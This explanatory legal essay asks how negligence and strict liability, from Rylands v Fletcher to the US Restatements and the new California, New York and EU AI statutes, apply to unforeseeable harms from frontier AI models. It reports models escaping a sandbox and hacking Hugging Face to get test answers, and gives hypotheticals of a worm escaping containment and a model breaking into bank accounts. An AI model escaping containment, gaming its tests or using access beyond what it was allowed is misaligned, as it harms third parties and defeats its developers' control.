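# Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities and the unforeseeable hazards of frontier AI

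## What must an AI developer foresee before it can be held liable?

Under the tort rule of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, anyone who carries on such an activity, such as storing explosives in a town, must pay for the harm it causes even after taking every reasonable precaution. The rule comes from Rylands v Fletcher, an 1868 English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. American lawyers know it mainly from the Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's summaries of US common law, which are not law but which courts often follow. Some legal scholars now want to apply the rule to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under negligence, the ordinary rule, a company pays only for dangers it could have anticipated, and a new model may have dangers that nobody anticipated.

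A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. Judges made most of tort law case by case, legislatures can change it, and each American state has its own version. Tort law applies to new technologies without a new statute. Everyone, including AI companies, owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). There is still so little regulation of AI development that tort law will be the main way of governing it for now, according to Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). American courts have begun to hear the first sizeable group of tort suits over general-purpose models, several of them about suicides that families blame on chatbots.

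### The parts of a negligence claim

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm. The harm must also fall within the scope of liability, which limits the consequences a defendant must pay for. English lawyers call this limit remoteness.

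In a hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers at an AI company ask a model under test to write a computer worm. The worm exploits a flaw in the company's containment, escapes and damages millions of machines around the world. The owner of a ruined machine would argue that the company owed a duty of care to people with computers on the network, that its containment fell below a reasonable standard, that reasonable containment would have kept the worm from reaching her, and that ruined machines are the kind of harm that containment was needed to prevent.

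A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated it. Foreseeability matters to duty, breach and scope of liability, though what must be foreseeable differs slightly for each.

A defendant owes a duty of care only if it could have foreseen danger to people in the plaintiff's position. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that a company owes care to "everyone foreseeably put at risk by its activities". The standard American illustration is Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad (1928). Two railway guards were helping a running passenger onto a train when he dropped a parcel that, unknown to them, held fireworks. The explosion knocked over some scales, which injured Helen Palsgraf further along the platform. New York's highest court rejected her claim because the guards could have foreseen damage to the parcel but no danger to her. In the worm case, the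 owners of networked computers would have little trouble showing that the danger to them was foreseeable.

A developer breaches its duty of care by omitting a precaution only if a reasonable developer would have had in mind the danger that the precaution guards against. A court will look at expert opinion, industry standards and safety statutes to decide which risks a reasonable developer would have had in mind.

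A careless defendant is liable only for the kinds of harm it should have foreseen, but it need not have foreseen exactly how the accident would happen. In the Wagon Mound case, a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, sparks from welding set it alight, and the fire damaged a wharf. The trial judge found that nobody could reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Australia, held that the ship's charterers did not have to pay for the fire, even though they should have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf. Two years later, in Hughes v Lord Advocate, the House of Lords compensated a boy who was burned when a paraffin lamp exploded in a manhole, because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on the lamp, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

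Much therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. In another hypothetical from van der Merwe and colleagues, a user tells a model to make money and the model breaks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer had predicted. They think this possibility was still arguably foreseeable to the developer. A developer can easily anticipate that a model given a goal may break the law to reach it, but may not be able to anticipate the particular method of intrusion. When a criminal misuses the model, most courts today treat the misuse as cutting off the developer's liability if the developer could not have foreseen it. However, public warnings from AI experts and the companies themselves make many forms of misuse hard to call unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues also call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and add that judges sometimes find an injury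 unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair. That flexibility could help or hurt an AI developer, and there is still too little case law to predict which.

### The Learned Hand formula

How much care is reasonable? The best-known American answer comes from Judge Learned Hand in United States v Carroll Towing (1947), a dispute over a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand compared three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident without it (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). A defendant who omits a precaution is negligent when

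B < P × L

Suppose that the company testing its model's ability to write worms could run the test on machines with no network connection, at an extra cost of $2 million. Its engineers think that without this step there is a 1 in 100 chance of a worm escaping, and that an escape would do $500 million of damage. The expected loss is 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million. Isolation costs less than that, so a company that skips it is negligent. If the chance of escape were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would fall to $500,000 and the company could lawfully go ahead without isolation. (The example assumes that isolation removes the risk altogether. Where a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of the reduction.)

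Juries seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, but the formula shows that negligence analysis assumes somebody has a hazard in mind and can say roughly how likely it is.

Before the fire in Sydney Harbour, nobody would have assigned any probability to the furnace oil burning. An AI company is in the same position when its model causes damage in a way that no evaluation team had listed, because there is no value for P, the probability of harm. If the court treats P as zero, then P × L is zero and no precaution was worth taking. If the court fills in a figure after the accident, it is judging the company by hindsight, which negligence law forbids. The other terms are missing too, since nobody can estimate the cost of a precaution against a danger that nobody has described.

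A court might instead ask whether the company should have spent more on looking for dangers. That is a sensible question, but the formula does not settle it, because the value of a search depends on how likely it is to find a danger and how bad that danger would be, and nobody knows either. A developer can learn something by counting how often its earlier models behaved unexpectedly, and it can release a new model to a few users first as a general safeguard. But the number of past surprises is a poor guide to how serious the next one will be, and so to how much the safeguard is worth.

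Courts deal with gaps in knowledge by asking what a reasonable defendant would have known at the time. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court decided when knitting companies in the English Midlands became liable for hearing loss among workers exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels over a working day. An official code of practice from 1972 had recommended a limit of 90. By three votes to two, the court held that the average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s and was not negligent before 1990. Two of the companies had understood by the start of 1983 that lower levels would harm some workers, so they became potentially liable from 1985, five years before the average employer.

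British safety law also contains a duty that sounds more demanding, to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading explanation comes from Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), in which a miner had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said that the mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave the risk alone only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. This gives safety more weight than Hand's comparison does, but the owner must still weigh the two sides before the accident, which is possible only for a hazard that someone has identified. Mrs Baker also relied on a duty of this type, in the Factories Act 1961. The majority of the Supreme Court held that both "safe" and "reasonably practicable" depend on the general knowledge and standards of the time, so the Act was no stricter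 than negligence on this point. According to *Factory fit* in the Solicitors Journal, the majority also thought that the disproportion need not be gross. The two dissenting judges accepted that a workplace could be judged unsafe in hindsight, but they too considered whether the risk was foreseeable when deciding what was reasonably practicable.

### Foreseeability in AI statutes

Legislators writing rules specifically for AI have kept the foreseeability requirement. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or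 a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework does not have to cover a danger that nobody could foresee, however many people it might kill, because such a danger is not a catastrophic risk under this definition.

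The reporting rules in the same statute go a little further, because they apply whether or not anyone could have foreseen the event. The duty to report begins only after harm has happened: a developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering that it has lost control of a frontier model and that someone has died or suffered bodily injury as a result.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, including the words "foreseeable and material" (New York State Legislature, *Section 1420*, 2026). The Assembly version of the bill that put the Act into its present form, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also included a statement of purpose calling for due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", a phrase also found in California's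 statute. Under that bill, the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but injured people gain no new right to sue.

Those people can still sue for negligence, and the statutes may affect their claims. Courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, while compliance does not usually protect a company completely. Neither rule gives much help to a plaintiff hurt by an unforeseeable failure, because the developer probably broke no statutory duty to plan for it, and the plaintiff would still have to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen it.

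The European Union's AI Act does slightly more to cover unforeseen hazards. The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and evaluate other risks found by monitoring the system in use. This last duty can cover a hazard that nobody predicted, but only after the system is on the market and has produced some sign of trouble. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act refers to "systemic risk", which the Commission's text of *Article 3* defines partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health and security. "Actual" covers harm that has already occurred. The EU's 2026 amendments did not change this definition, as the marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's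 *Article 3* shows.

### Strict liability

Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, an essay by a critic of strict liability for AI, gives the example of a neighbour whose dog gets through the fence and damages a car. The neighbour pays no matter how well he built the fence, so nobody has to work out what a better fence would have cost or how likely the dog was to escape. In a case against an AI developer, a court would likewise not have to compare B with P × L, so it would not need an estimate that nobody had made.

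The plaintiff would still have to prove that the model caused her harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of liability. Strict liability may also depend on foreseeability in less obvious ways. Under the traditional common law, a dog's owner was strictly liable for a bite only if he already knew, or had reason to know, that this particular dog was dangerous. For abnormally dangerous activities, American courts consider, among other things, how large the risks are and how far reasonable care can reduce them, and it is hard to see how a judge could assess either without some idea of what might go wrong. So even if a court did not ask whether the developer should have foreseen the accident, it might still ask whether anyone could have foreseen that training or releasing such a model was dangerous at all.

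Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis of liability for AI developers, against a body of scholarship that mostly prefers other rules. For capabilities and failures that nobody could have identified in advance, the main questions are whether dropping the foreseeability requirement works better and how much foreseeability the strict liability rules still require.

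## What did Rylands v Fletcher decide, and how did foreseeability return to it?

Thomas Fletcher, the plaintiff in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), would have struggled to win in negligence. According to the House of Lords' judgment, he worked a coal mine near a mill owned by John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks, who hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir. Five shafts from old coal workings lay under the site. They were filled with soil and rubbish and led down to horizontal passages, which Fletcher's own digging had broken into from the other side. As the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and ran along the passages into his mine.

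The engineer and contractor seem to have noticed the filled shafts but did not take reasonable care over them. Rylands and Horrocks took no part in the work and knew of no weakness. Clients were not generally liable for the carelessness of independent contractors, so Fletcher needed a rule that did not depend on the owners' fault.

Fletcher lost in the Court of Exchequer but won on appeal in 1866, when Mr Justice Blackburn stated the rule. Anyone who, for his own purposes, brings onto his land and stores something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" is entirely responsible for containing it. If it gets out, he must pay for all the damage that naturally follows. Blackburn compared the reservoir to straying cattle, a leaking privy and the fumes of an alkali works. The owner might have an excuse if the escape was the plaintiff's own fault or an act of God, meaning an extraordinary natural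 event, but neither had happened.

The House of Lords agreed, and Lord Cairns added a distinction. If water had gathered on the land through its natural use and drained into the mine, Fletcher could not have complained, and it would have been up to him to leave a barrier. But the mill owners bore the risk because they had put the land to a "non-natural use" by bringing in water that would not otherwise have been there. Lord Cranworth said the owner must pay "however careful he may have been".

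None of these judges asked whether the mill owners could have foreseen the route the water took. The danger of stored water was common knowledge. Two reservoirs had burst in recent memory, and the second, at Dale Dyke in 1864, killed 238 people, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), which draws on research by the legal historian A.W.B. Simpson. Blackburn described the thing as one that the owner "knows will be mischievous" on a neighbour's property. So in 1868 an owner could be liable for an unforeseeable accident, but it was unclear whether he had to foresee anything about the danger.

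### Read v Lyons

In the United States, the rule grew into a general liability for dangerous activities. The House of Lords prevented this in England in Read v J. Lyons and Co (1947). Norah Read was inspecting munitions at a factory during the Second World War when a shell exploded and injured her. She did not allege negligence. Everyone involved knew that making explosive shells was dangerous, so foreseeability was no obstacle to her claim. She lost because the rule applies only when the dangerous thing escapes from land under the defendant's control, and she was injured inside the factory.

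### Cambridge Water

What the owner had to foresee remained unsettled until the House of Lords decided *Cambridge Water Company v. Eastern Counties Leather plc* (1993). Eastern Counties Leather ran a tannery at Sawston. It degreased pelts with perchloroethene (PCE) and used between 50,000 and 100,000 litres of solvent a year. Until 1976, workers tipped the solvent into the machines from 40-gallon drums and regularly spilled a little on the concrete floor. At least 3,200 litres ended up in the ground. PCE evaporates quickly in air and hardly dissolves in water, so nobody expected it to spread. The trial judge found that a reasonable supervisor would have foreseen only that fumes from a large spill might overcome somebody.

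In fact the solvent sank through the floor and down through the chalk until a less permeable layer stopped it about 50 metres below ground. There it formed pools and slowly dissolved into the groundwater, which carried it about eight metres a day towards a borehole 1.3 miles from the tannery. Cambridge Water had bought the borehole in 1976 after tests showed the water was wholesome. In 1983 a chemist at the company's testing laboratory tested the tap water in his own home and found PCE. The company closed the borehole that October and later developed another source. Nobody held the water to be dangerous to health, but rules that followed a 1980 European directive made it unlawful to supply as drinking water from 1985.

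The Court of Appeal awarded Cambridge Water just over £1 million plus interest, but the House of Lords unanimously reversed the award. Lord Goff, who gave the reasons, held that a defendant is liable under the rule only for damage of a kind it could reasonably have foreseen.

Lord Goff found support for requiring foreseeability in Blackburn's words, such as "likely" and "knows", and in the rule's origins in private nuisance, the tort that protects people's use of their land against interference by neighbours. The Privy Council had already required foreseeability of the kind of damage in nuisance, in a second case about the Sydney Harbour fire, and Lord Goff saw no reason to impose stricter liability for an isolated escape.

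Two older cases pointed the other way. In 1908 a tramway company had to pay for nursery plants damaged by fumes from creosoted paving blocks, although such blocks had been used for years with no known harm. In Rainham Chemicals in 1921, a company was liable when dinitrophenol exploded in a factory fire, although nobody had known the chemical to explode before. These are the closest English precedents for an AI system that does damage of a kind nobody thought possible. Lord Goff called them "a very fragile base" for rejecting foreseeability. In Rainham the company seems to have admitted that the rule applied, and the House of Lords never considered the point.

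Lord Goff otherwise kept liability strict. A defendant who could have foreseen the kind of damage is liable for an escape even if it took every reasonable care to prevent it. Suppose the tannery had known that PCE could spoil drinking water, and had laid a floor that every engineer thought leakproof. If the solvent got through anyway, the tannery would not have been negligent, but it would have been liable under Rylands v Fletcher. It could not have avoided liability by arguing that tanneries commonly use solvents or that it provided local jobs. Lord Goff thought the storage of chemicals in large quantities "an almost classic case of non-natural use".

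The timing of the foresight also matters. Lord Goff held that the tannery did not have to pay even for damage done after the danger became known. It was arguable that it should, because by the time of the trial everyone knew what PCE could do to a water supply, and the pools under the tannery were still leaking. But the solvent had passed out of the tannery's control and was "irretrievably lost in the ground below", so liability depended on what the company could have foreseen when it brought in, kept and used the PCE.

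Lord Goff also considered the broader principle that anyone who carries on an ultra-hazardous operation should pay for the harm it does, as part of the cost of the business. He thought Read v Lyons had ruled this out. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, had also warned in 1970 that "ultra-hazardous" was too uncertain a test. Lord Goff preferred to leave the matter to Parliament, because a statute can name the activities it covers and set the limits of liability. He inferred that even the American rule covers only activities that any reasonable operator would readily recognise as capable of causing harm.

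Lee (1994), in *Cambridge Water v. Eastern Counties Leather*, called the case "The Polluter's Charter", while accepting that liability remains strict once the damage is foreseeable. The label is a little unfair, since the tannery could not have known that it was polluting anything. But Cambridge Water could not have known either, and it bore the whole loss although the solvent came from the tannery's business.

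### Transco and Stannard

Ten years later, in *Transco plc v Stockport MBC* (2003), the House of Lords refused to replace strict liability with a rule based on fault. Stockport council owned a tower block, and the pipe supplying water to its 66 flats failed and leaked for a long time before anyone noticed, according to Estates Gazette's *Transco plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council*. An embankment supporting Transco's gas main collapsed, and Transco sued for the cost of repairs. The judges held that piping water to flats is an ordinary use of land, so the council did not have to pay.

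The judges did make the rule harder to use. Building Law Monthly's *The Scope of the Rule in Rylands v Fletcher* describes the decision as an attempt to restate the rule with more certainty. In Lord Bingham's version, the defendant must have recognised, or ought to have recognised by the standards of the time and place, that the thing posed an exceptionally high risk if it escaped, however unlikely an escape may have seemed. A claimant therefore has to show that the defendant could have foreseen both the danger of the thing and the kind of damage it did. The judges also treated the rule as a branch of nuisance that protects interests in land, which rules out claims for death or personal injury. Lord Hoffmann observed that counsel could not find any successful claim since the Second World War.

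Stannard v Gore (2012) shows how the requirement of "escape" can limit strict liability. An electrical fire broke out at a tyre-fitting business in Hereford, spread to about 3,000 stored tyres and destroyed the neighbouring premises. The trial judge found no negligence but held the owner strictly liable. The Court of Appeal rejected strict liability. The owner had brought tyres onto his land, but only the fire had escaped. The tyres were also not exceptionally dangerous to keep, and storing them was not an unusual use of that land. The neighbour's claim therefore failed, even though anyone can foresee that burning tyres may set fire to the building next door.

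### Australia and India

In Burnie Port Authority v General Jones (1994), the High Court of Australia ruled by five votes to two that Rylands v Fletcher was no longer a separate rule and had become part of negligence. General Jones kept frozen vegetables in a cold store in the port authority's building in Tasmania. During building work, a contractor's welding set fire to cartons of insulating material, and the fire destroyed the vegetables. The authority still had to pay, because the majority held that someone who brings a dangerous substance or activity onto land has a duty of care they cannot delegate, and so is liable for a contractor's carelessness as well as their own. The more dangerous the activity, the more care they must take, until the duty comes close to a guarantee of safety.

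Fletcher would probably have won under the Australian rule too, since his neighbours' contractors were careless. A plaintiff would lose if everyone had been careful and the accident came from a danger that no reasonable person would have foreseen. All the foreseeability requirements of negligence therefore apply again in Australia.

Indian law moved in the opposite direction. In December 1985, a year after the Bhopal disaster, oleum gas leaked from a Shriram plant in Delhi. In M.C. Mehta v Union of India (1986), the Supreme Court held that the nineteenth-century rule in Rylands v Fletcher did not meet the needs of a modern industrial economy. It held instead that a company that runs a hazardous or inherently dangerous industry must compensate everyone harmed by an accident in its operations, inside or outside the premises. The company cannot rely on any of the English exceptions, such as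 an act of God or the act of a stranger, and a larger and richer company must pay more.

One reason the court gave in Mehta is directly relevant to unknown hazards, namely that only the company has the resources to discover the dangers of its operations and guard against them. Under the court's principle, a company can be liable without having foreseen the accident or the kind of harm, but only if its industry is hazardous or inherently dangerous. That is hard to decide if nobody yet knows what an activity can do. Mehta did not test the principle against an unknown danger, because oleum was a known poison and the judges left the victims to claim compensation in separate proceedings.

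### Can an AI model escape from land?

An incident in July 2026 looked rather like a modern Rylands v Fletcher. According to UK Human Rights Blog, OpenAI was testing two models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that brought material into the sandbox. Once online, they inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, probably held the answers to their test problems, and they hacked its systems to get them. At its height, the attack seems to have involved 1,200 AI agents, which coordinated through a message board they had created.

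The flaw in the sandbox resembles the old mine shafts in Rylands. The writer thinks an agent able to conspire with other agents is certainly "likely to do mischief if it escapes". If Cambridge Water applied, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying it did not know about the flaw. It would have to argue that the kind of harm was unforeseeable, which is difficult when the harm is a break-in by models that are good at hacking.

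The English rule is hard to apply to AI because it concerns land. When a model attacks a website, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can stay on the developer's servers while only commands travel over the network. On the reasoning in Stannard, the dangerous thing has then stayed where it was, as the tyres did. A claimant could answer that Blackburn's rule covered fumes that left an alkali works, and that a model's commands are more like those fumes. That argument is respectable, but it would extend a rule that the courts have been narrowing for decades.

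Developers also often rent their computing power, so the servers may stand on someone else's land. This need not defeat a claim under Rylands, because the reservoir was not entirely on the defendants' property and the House of Lords in 1868 treated the land as theirs. A court would still ask who controlled the place from which the model escaped.

The victim's loss is harder to fit within the rule. Cambridge Water could sue because the solvent spoiled water it was entitled to draw from its own land. Stolen passwords and corrupted files do not obviously interfere with anybody's land, though a cyberattack that wrecked a power station's machinery would come closer. The rule does not cover deaths or injuries that a model causes.

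The theft of model weights looks more like an escape, because a working copy of the dangerous thing leaves the premises. But since Rickards v Lothian (1913), in which an unknown person blocked a washbasin and flooded the floor below, a defendant has not been liable under the rule for a stranger's malicious act. A victim would normally have to argue that the developer should have expected the theft and guarded against it, which is close to an argument in negligence.

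If a developer deliberately publishes a model's weights, it is odd to call that an escape. Lord Goff's remarks about the pools of solvent would give the developer a further defence. Nobody can recall published weights, so if a new kind of danger came to light a year later, the developer could argue that the model had left its control before anyone could have foreseen that kind of harm.

A court could drop the link with land and create a broader strict liability for AI, but a post on UK Human Rights Blog considers this unlikely. Most of the reported incidents could support a claim in negligence, and trespass to goods, the tort of interfering with another person's property, may fill some of the gaps. The post also accepts that the first escape of this kind may not have been foreseeable or negligent, while later ones may be, so the first victim might have no claim in negligence.

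### English statements on AI liability

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers, published the fullest recent account of English law on the subject. Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately and concludes that English law can largely cope without a special regime for AI (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind the courts (Mills & Reeve, *FutureProof*, 2026), though judges have often cited the group's earlier statements on digital assets.

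Strict liability mostly does not apply to AI. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, unless they were negligent or deliberately at fault, those who develop, deploy or operate an AI system will generally not be liable to anyone with whom they have no contract. The exception is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which can apply when AI forms part of a physical product, such as a self-driving car, and causes death, injury or damage to private property. The Act does not cover a chatbot supplied over the internet. The taskforce also thinks that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable uses of the model, so a person hurt by such a use may have no claim against the developer in negligence or strict liability.

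According to the Law Gazette, Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, acknowledged that the consultation had raised this problem of "liability gaps", including harm that results from a reasonable decision to use AI. Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI draft statement* (2026) reports that the panel at a consultation event in January 2026 thought extending strict liability to software would be a matter for Parliament. Lord Goff had said much the same about strict liability for high-risk operations in general.

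The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that makes no proposals for reform, gives the example of a household robot with an AI system that injures an infant while cleaning. The companies behind it had tested it rigorously and met every standard, the robot had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests, and nobody can work out why it did so now. The Commission thinks the harm may well count as foreseeable, because a robot that moves around the same rooms as a child might hurt the child for whatever reason. It writes that "With AI, unexpected outcomes are expected." But if the companies took all reasonable precautions, they did not breach their duty of care, and the child's family gets nothing in negligence. A strict rule that copied Cambridge Water's treatment of foreseeability, without the restriction to land, would make the companies liable, because injury to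 a child is a foreseeable kind of harm and careful testing would be no defence.

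## When does American law call an activity abnormally dangerous?

American judges made blasting companies pay for damage, however careful the companies had been, even while many judges still doubted Rylands v Fletcher. In the leading case, Exner v Sherman Power Construction (1931), a company's store of dynamite exploded and hurt people who lived about 935 feet away. A federal appeals court held the company liable without proof of fault. The judges thought a business that keeps large amounts of explosives should bear the loss, because the neighbours' only connection with the explosion was that it injured them. The American Law Institute turned Rylands and such cases into a general rule in 1938, and has rewritten the test twice since.

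### Ultrahazardous activities

The first Restatement of Torts imposed strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities. An activity was ultrahazardous if it carried a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate and was not a matter of common usage, a test Justice Matthews (1978) quotes in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co*. According to the official comments, storing explosives met both conditions, because no precaution makes it reasonably certain that explosives will not go off and because comparatively few people handle them.

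The drafters also limited who could claim. Judge Hamley (1954), in *Foster v. Preston Mill Co*, quotes the rule that the operator was liable only to people whom he "should recognize as likely to be harmed" if the activity went wrong despite every precaution. The operator had to be able to foresee who was in danger, much as in *Palsgraf*, but did not have to foresee what would set off the accident. This fits Lord Goff's inference in *Cambridge Water* that the American rule covers only activities a reasonable operator would recognise as dangerous.

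### The six factors

In the Second Restatement (1977), the Institute changed the name to "abnormally dangerous" activities and replaced the two conditions with six factors in section 520. A judge, not a jury, considers:

- whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm
- whether the harm is likely to be great
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
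- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

An activity does not have to meet all six factors, but one alone is usually not enough. Because of the last two, the answer can depend on local circumstances. According to the comments, a properly run rural oil well is not abnormally dangerous in Texas or Oklahoma, but courts in Kansas and Indiana have decided otherwise.

Washington's Supreme Court used a draft of these factors in Siegler v Kuhlman (1972), one of several decisions in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*. In November 1967, a trailer carrying 4,800 gallons of petrol broke away from a truck near Olympia and landed upside down on the road below. Carol House, who was 17, drove into the spilled petrol and died in the fire. Nobody established why the trailer came loose. The driver had checked the hitch before setting out, and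 the defendants had evidence that two springs had broken under stress that no inspection could have predicted. The jury apparently found no negligence. The Supreme Court held the defendants strictly liable anyway, because hauling thousands of gallons of petrol along public highways remains extremely dangerous even when everyone is careful. It also reasoned that a petrol fire tends to destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

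The defendants in Siegler may have been unable to foresee the accident, but everyone knew that petrol burns. Dyer v Maine Drilling & Blasting (2009) involved a similar mix of known danger and unpredictable damage. A company building roads for a new bridge set off more than 100 blasts near Vera Dyer's home, the closest about 100 feet away. Her sons found that the middle of the basement floor had dropped as much as three inches. Six of the blasts had slightly exceeded a federal guideline for vibration. The family's engineer testified that even blasts within the guideline could damage the house if it stood on loose fill of unknown origin, which can shift unpredictably.

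Maine's highest court had required proof of negligence in blasting cases since the 1950s. It now abandoned that rule and adopted the six factors, leaving the trial court to decide whether this blasting was abnormally dangerous and whether it had caused the damage. By then at least 41 states had some form of strict liability for blasting. Most of them made the blaster pay once the victim had proved causation, without weighing any factors.

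### When care would have been enough

Outside blasting, plaintiffs often lose on the third factor. Judge Richard Posner (1990) wrote the best-known opinion refusing strict liability on this ground, in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company*. In January 1979, the chemical manufacturer American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and highly toxic liquid, into a leased railway tank car in Louisiana. The car leaked at a rail yard in the suburbs of Chicago. About 3,000 residents had to leave their homes, and the state ordered the railroad that owned the yard to clean up. The cleanup cost just under $1 million, and the railroad sued Cyanamid.

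The trial judge imposed strict liability, as Sykes (2007) recounts in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*. He reasoned that no amount of care could rule out a spill, that very few companies ship the chemical in such quantities, and that the yard was next to people's homes. Posner and his colleagues reversed the decision. They reasoned that acrylonitrile does not corrode its container, so a carefully maintained tank car will hardly ever spill it. Somebody's carelessness had caused this leak, and negligence law could deal with that. Posner was also not persuaded that Cyanamid should have avoided Chicago, because American railway lines meet in big cities, and a detour might mean a longer journey on worse track, with a greater chance of an accident.

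Sykes thinks the result is sensible but would have preferred a different reason. The railroad was in the business of moving dangerous chemicals and was linked to Cyanamid by a chain of contracts, so the court could have held that the railroad had accepted the risk.

Posner's approach suits a danger people understand well. He could say that care would have prevented the spill because engineers know how tank cars leak. If nobody knows how an activity might cause harm, the same factor can help either side. The plaintiff can argue that no reasonable precaution eliminates a danger nobody has identified, and the defendant can reply that there is no evidence of a high risk.

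New Meadows v Washington Water Power (1984), also in Open Casebook, shows how much danger must remain after reasonable care. A contractor laying telephone cable had allegedly damaged an underground gas pipe. Seven years later, gas that could not rise through the frozen ground travelled several blocks into the drain field of Mark Brown's rented house. When he tried to light an oil stove, the gas exploded, seriously injuring him and destroying the house. Washington's Supreme Court accepted that some pipes will always leak, but held that the third factor concerns only a high degree of risk, and that inspections, corrosion control and adding a smell to the gas bring the risk below that level. Brown therefore had to prove negligence. An activity is not abnormally dangerous just because it caused an accident that nobody could have predicted.

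### Making a dangerous thing and using it

A plaintiff can also lose because the danger comes from someone else's activity. In July 1982, an inmate escaping from an Oregon jail shot Irving Burkett in the head with a .22 calibre handgun small enough to wear as a decoration on a belt buckle. Burkett sued the manufacturers, arguing that such shootings were entirely foreseeable and that designing, making and selling the gun met all six factors.

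Justice Jones (1985), in *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc*, rejected the claim for the Oregon Supreme Court because making and marketing the gun was not dangerous apart from what a buyer might later do with it. Oregon's courts had imposed strict liability for burning fields, spraying herbicide from aircraft and storing natural gas, but in each case the defendant's own activity was dangerous. Jones allowed that using a small, concealable handgun might arguably qualify. He quoted federal judge John Minor Wisdom, who had written that the rule covers activities that can directly harm people "in the vicinity". Burkett lost even though the court took his allegations as true, including the one about foreseeability. Anyone who wants strict liability for the maker of a dangerous product has to answer the objection that the danger lies in its use, as well as any argument about unknown hazards.

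### The two conditions of the Third Restatement

In a 2010 volume of the Third Restatement, the Institute returned to a two-part test. Under section 20, set out in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

The drafters made foreseeability of the danger part of the definition. If nobody could have foreseen that an activity carried a serious risk of physical harm, it is not abnormally dangerous under section 20, however much damage it does. But the plaintiff does not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the particular accident.

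A hypothetical from Lewis & Clark Law School illustrates the difference. A farmer burns the dry straw on his 50 acres after taking every reasonable precaution. About 10 per cent of such fires escape anyway, and those that do usually cause substantial damage. This time an unexpected wind carries the fire onto his neighbour's land. The farmer may have had no reason to expect the wind, but he could foresee that the fire might escape, so the first condition is met. His liability then depends on whether burning fields is common usage.

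The phrase about reasonable care applies to "all actors", including users, victims and bystanders, so a danger that arises only when other people are careless does not count towards the first condition. This makes it harder to win a case like Burkett's, where the danger came from a criminal.

Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, welcomed the simpler test. The drafters stopped weighing the activity's value to the community directly because they thought value matters mainly to whether it is negligent to carry on the activity at all. Judges do not have to follow the drafters. When Maine adopted the Second Restatement in 2009, the court's majority approved of it for taking social value into account.

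Simons was more critical of the common usage condition, which the drafters interpreted very broadly. An activity can be in common usage even if only one company carries it on, as when a single utility supplies gas or electricity to most of the homes in a town. The drafters explain in the comments that most people are "connected" to the activity through the pipes and wires. Simons asks why the landowner next to a blasting site is not connected to the blasting in the same way. Judges have classed so many activities as common or controllable that in some states only blasting qualifies for strict liability.

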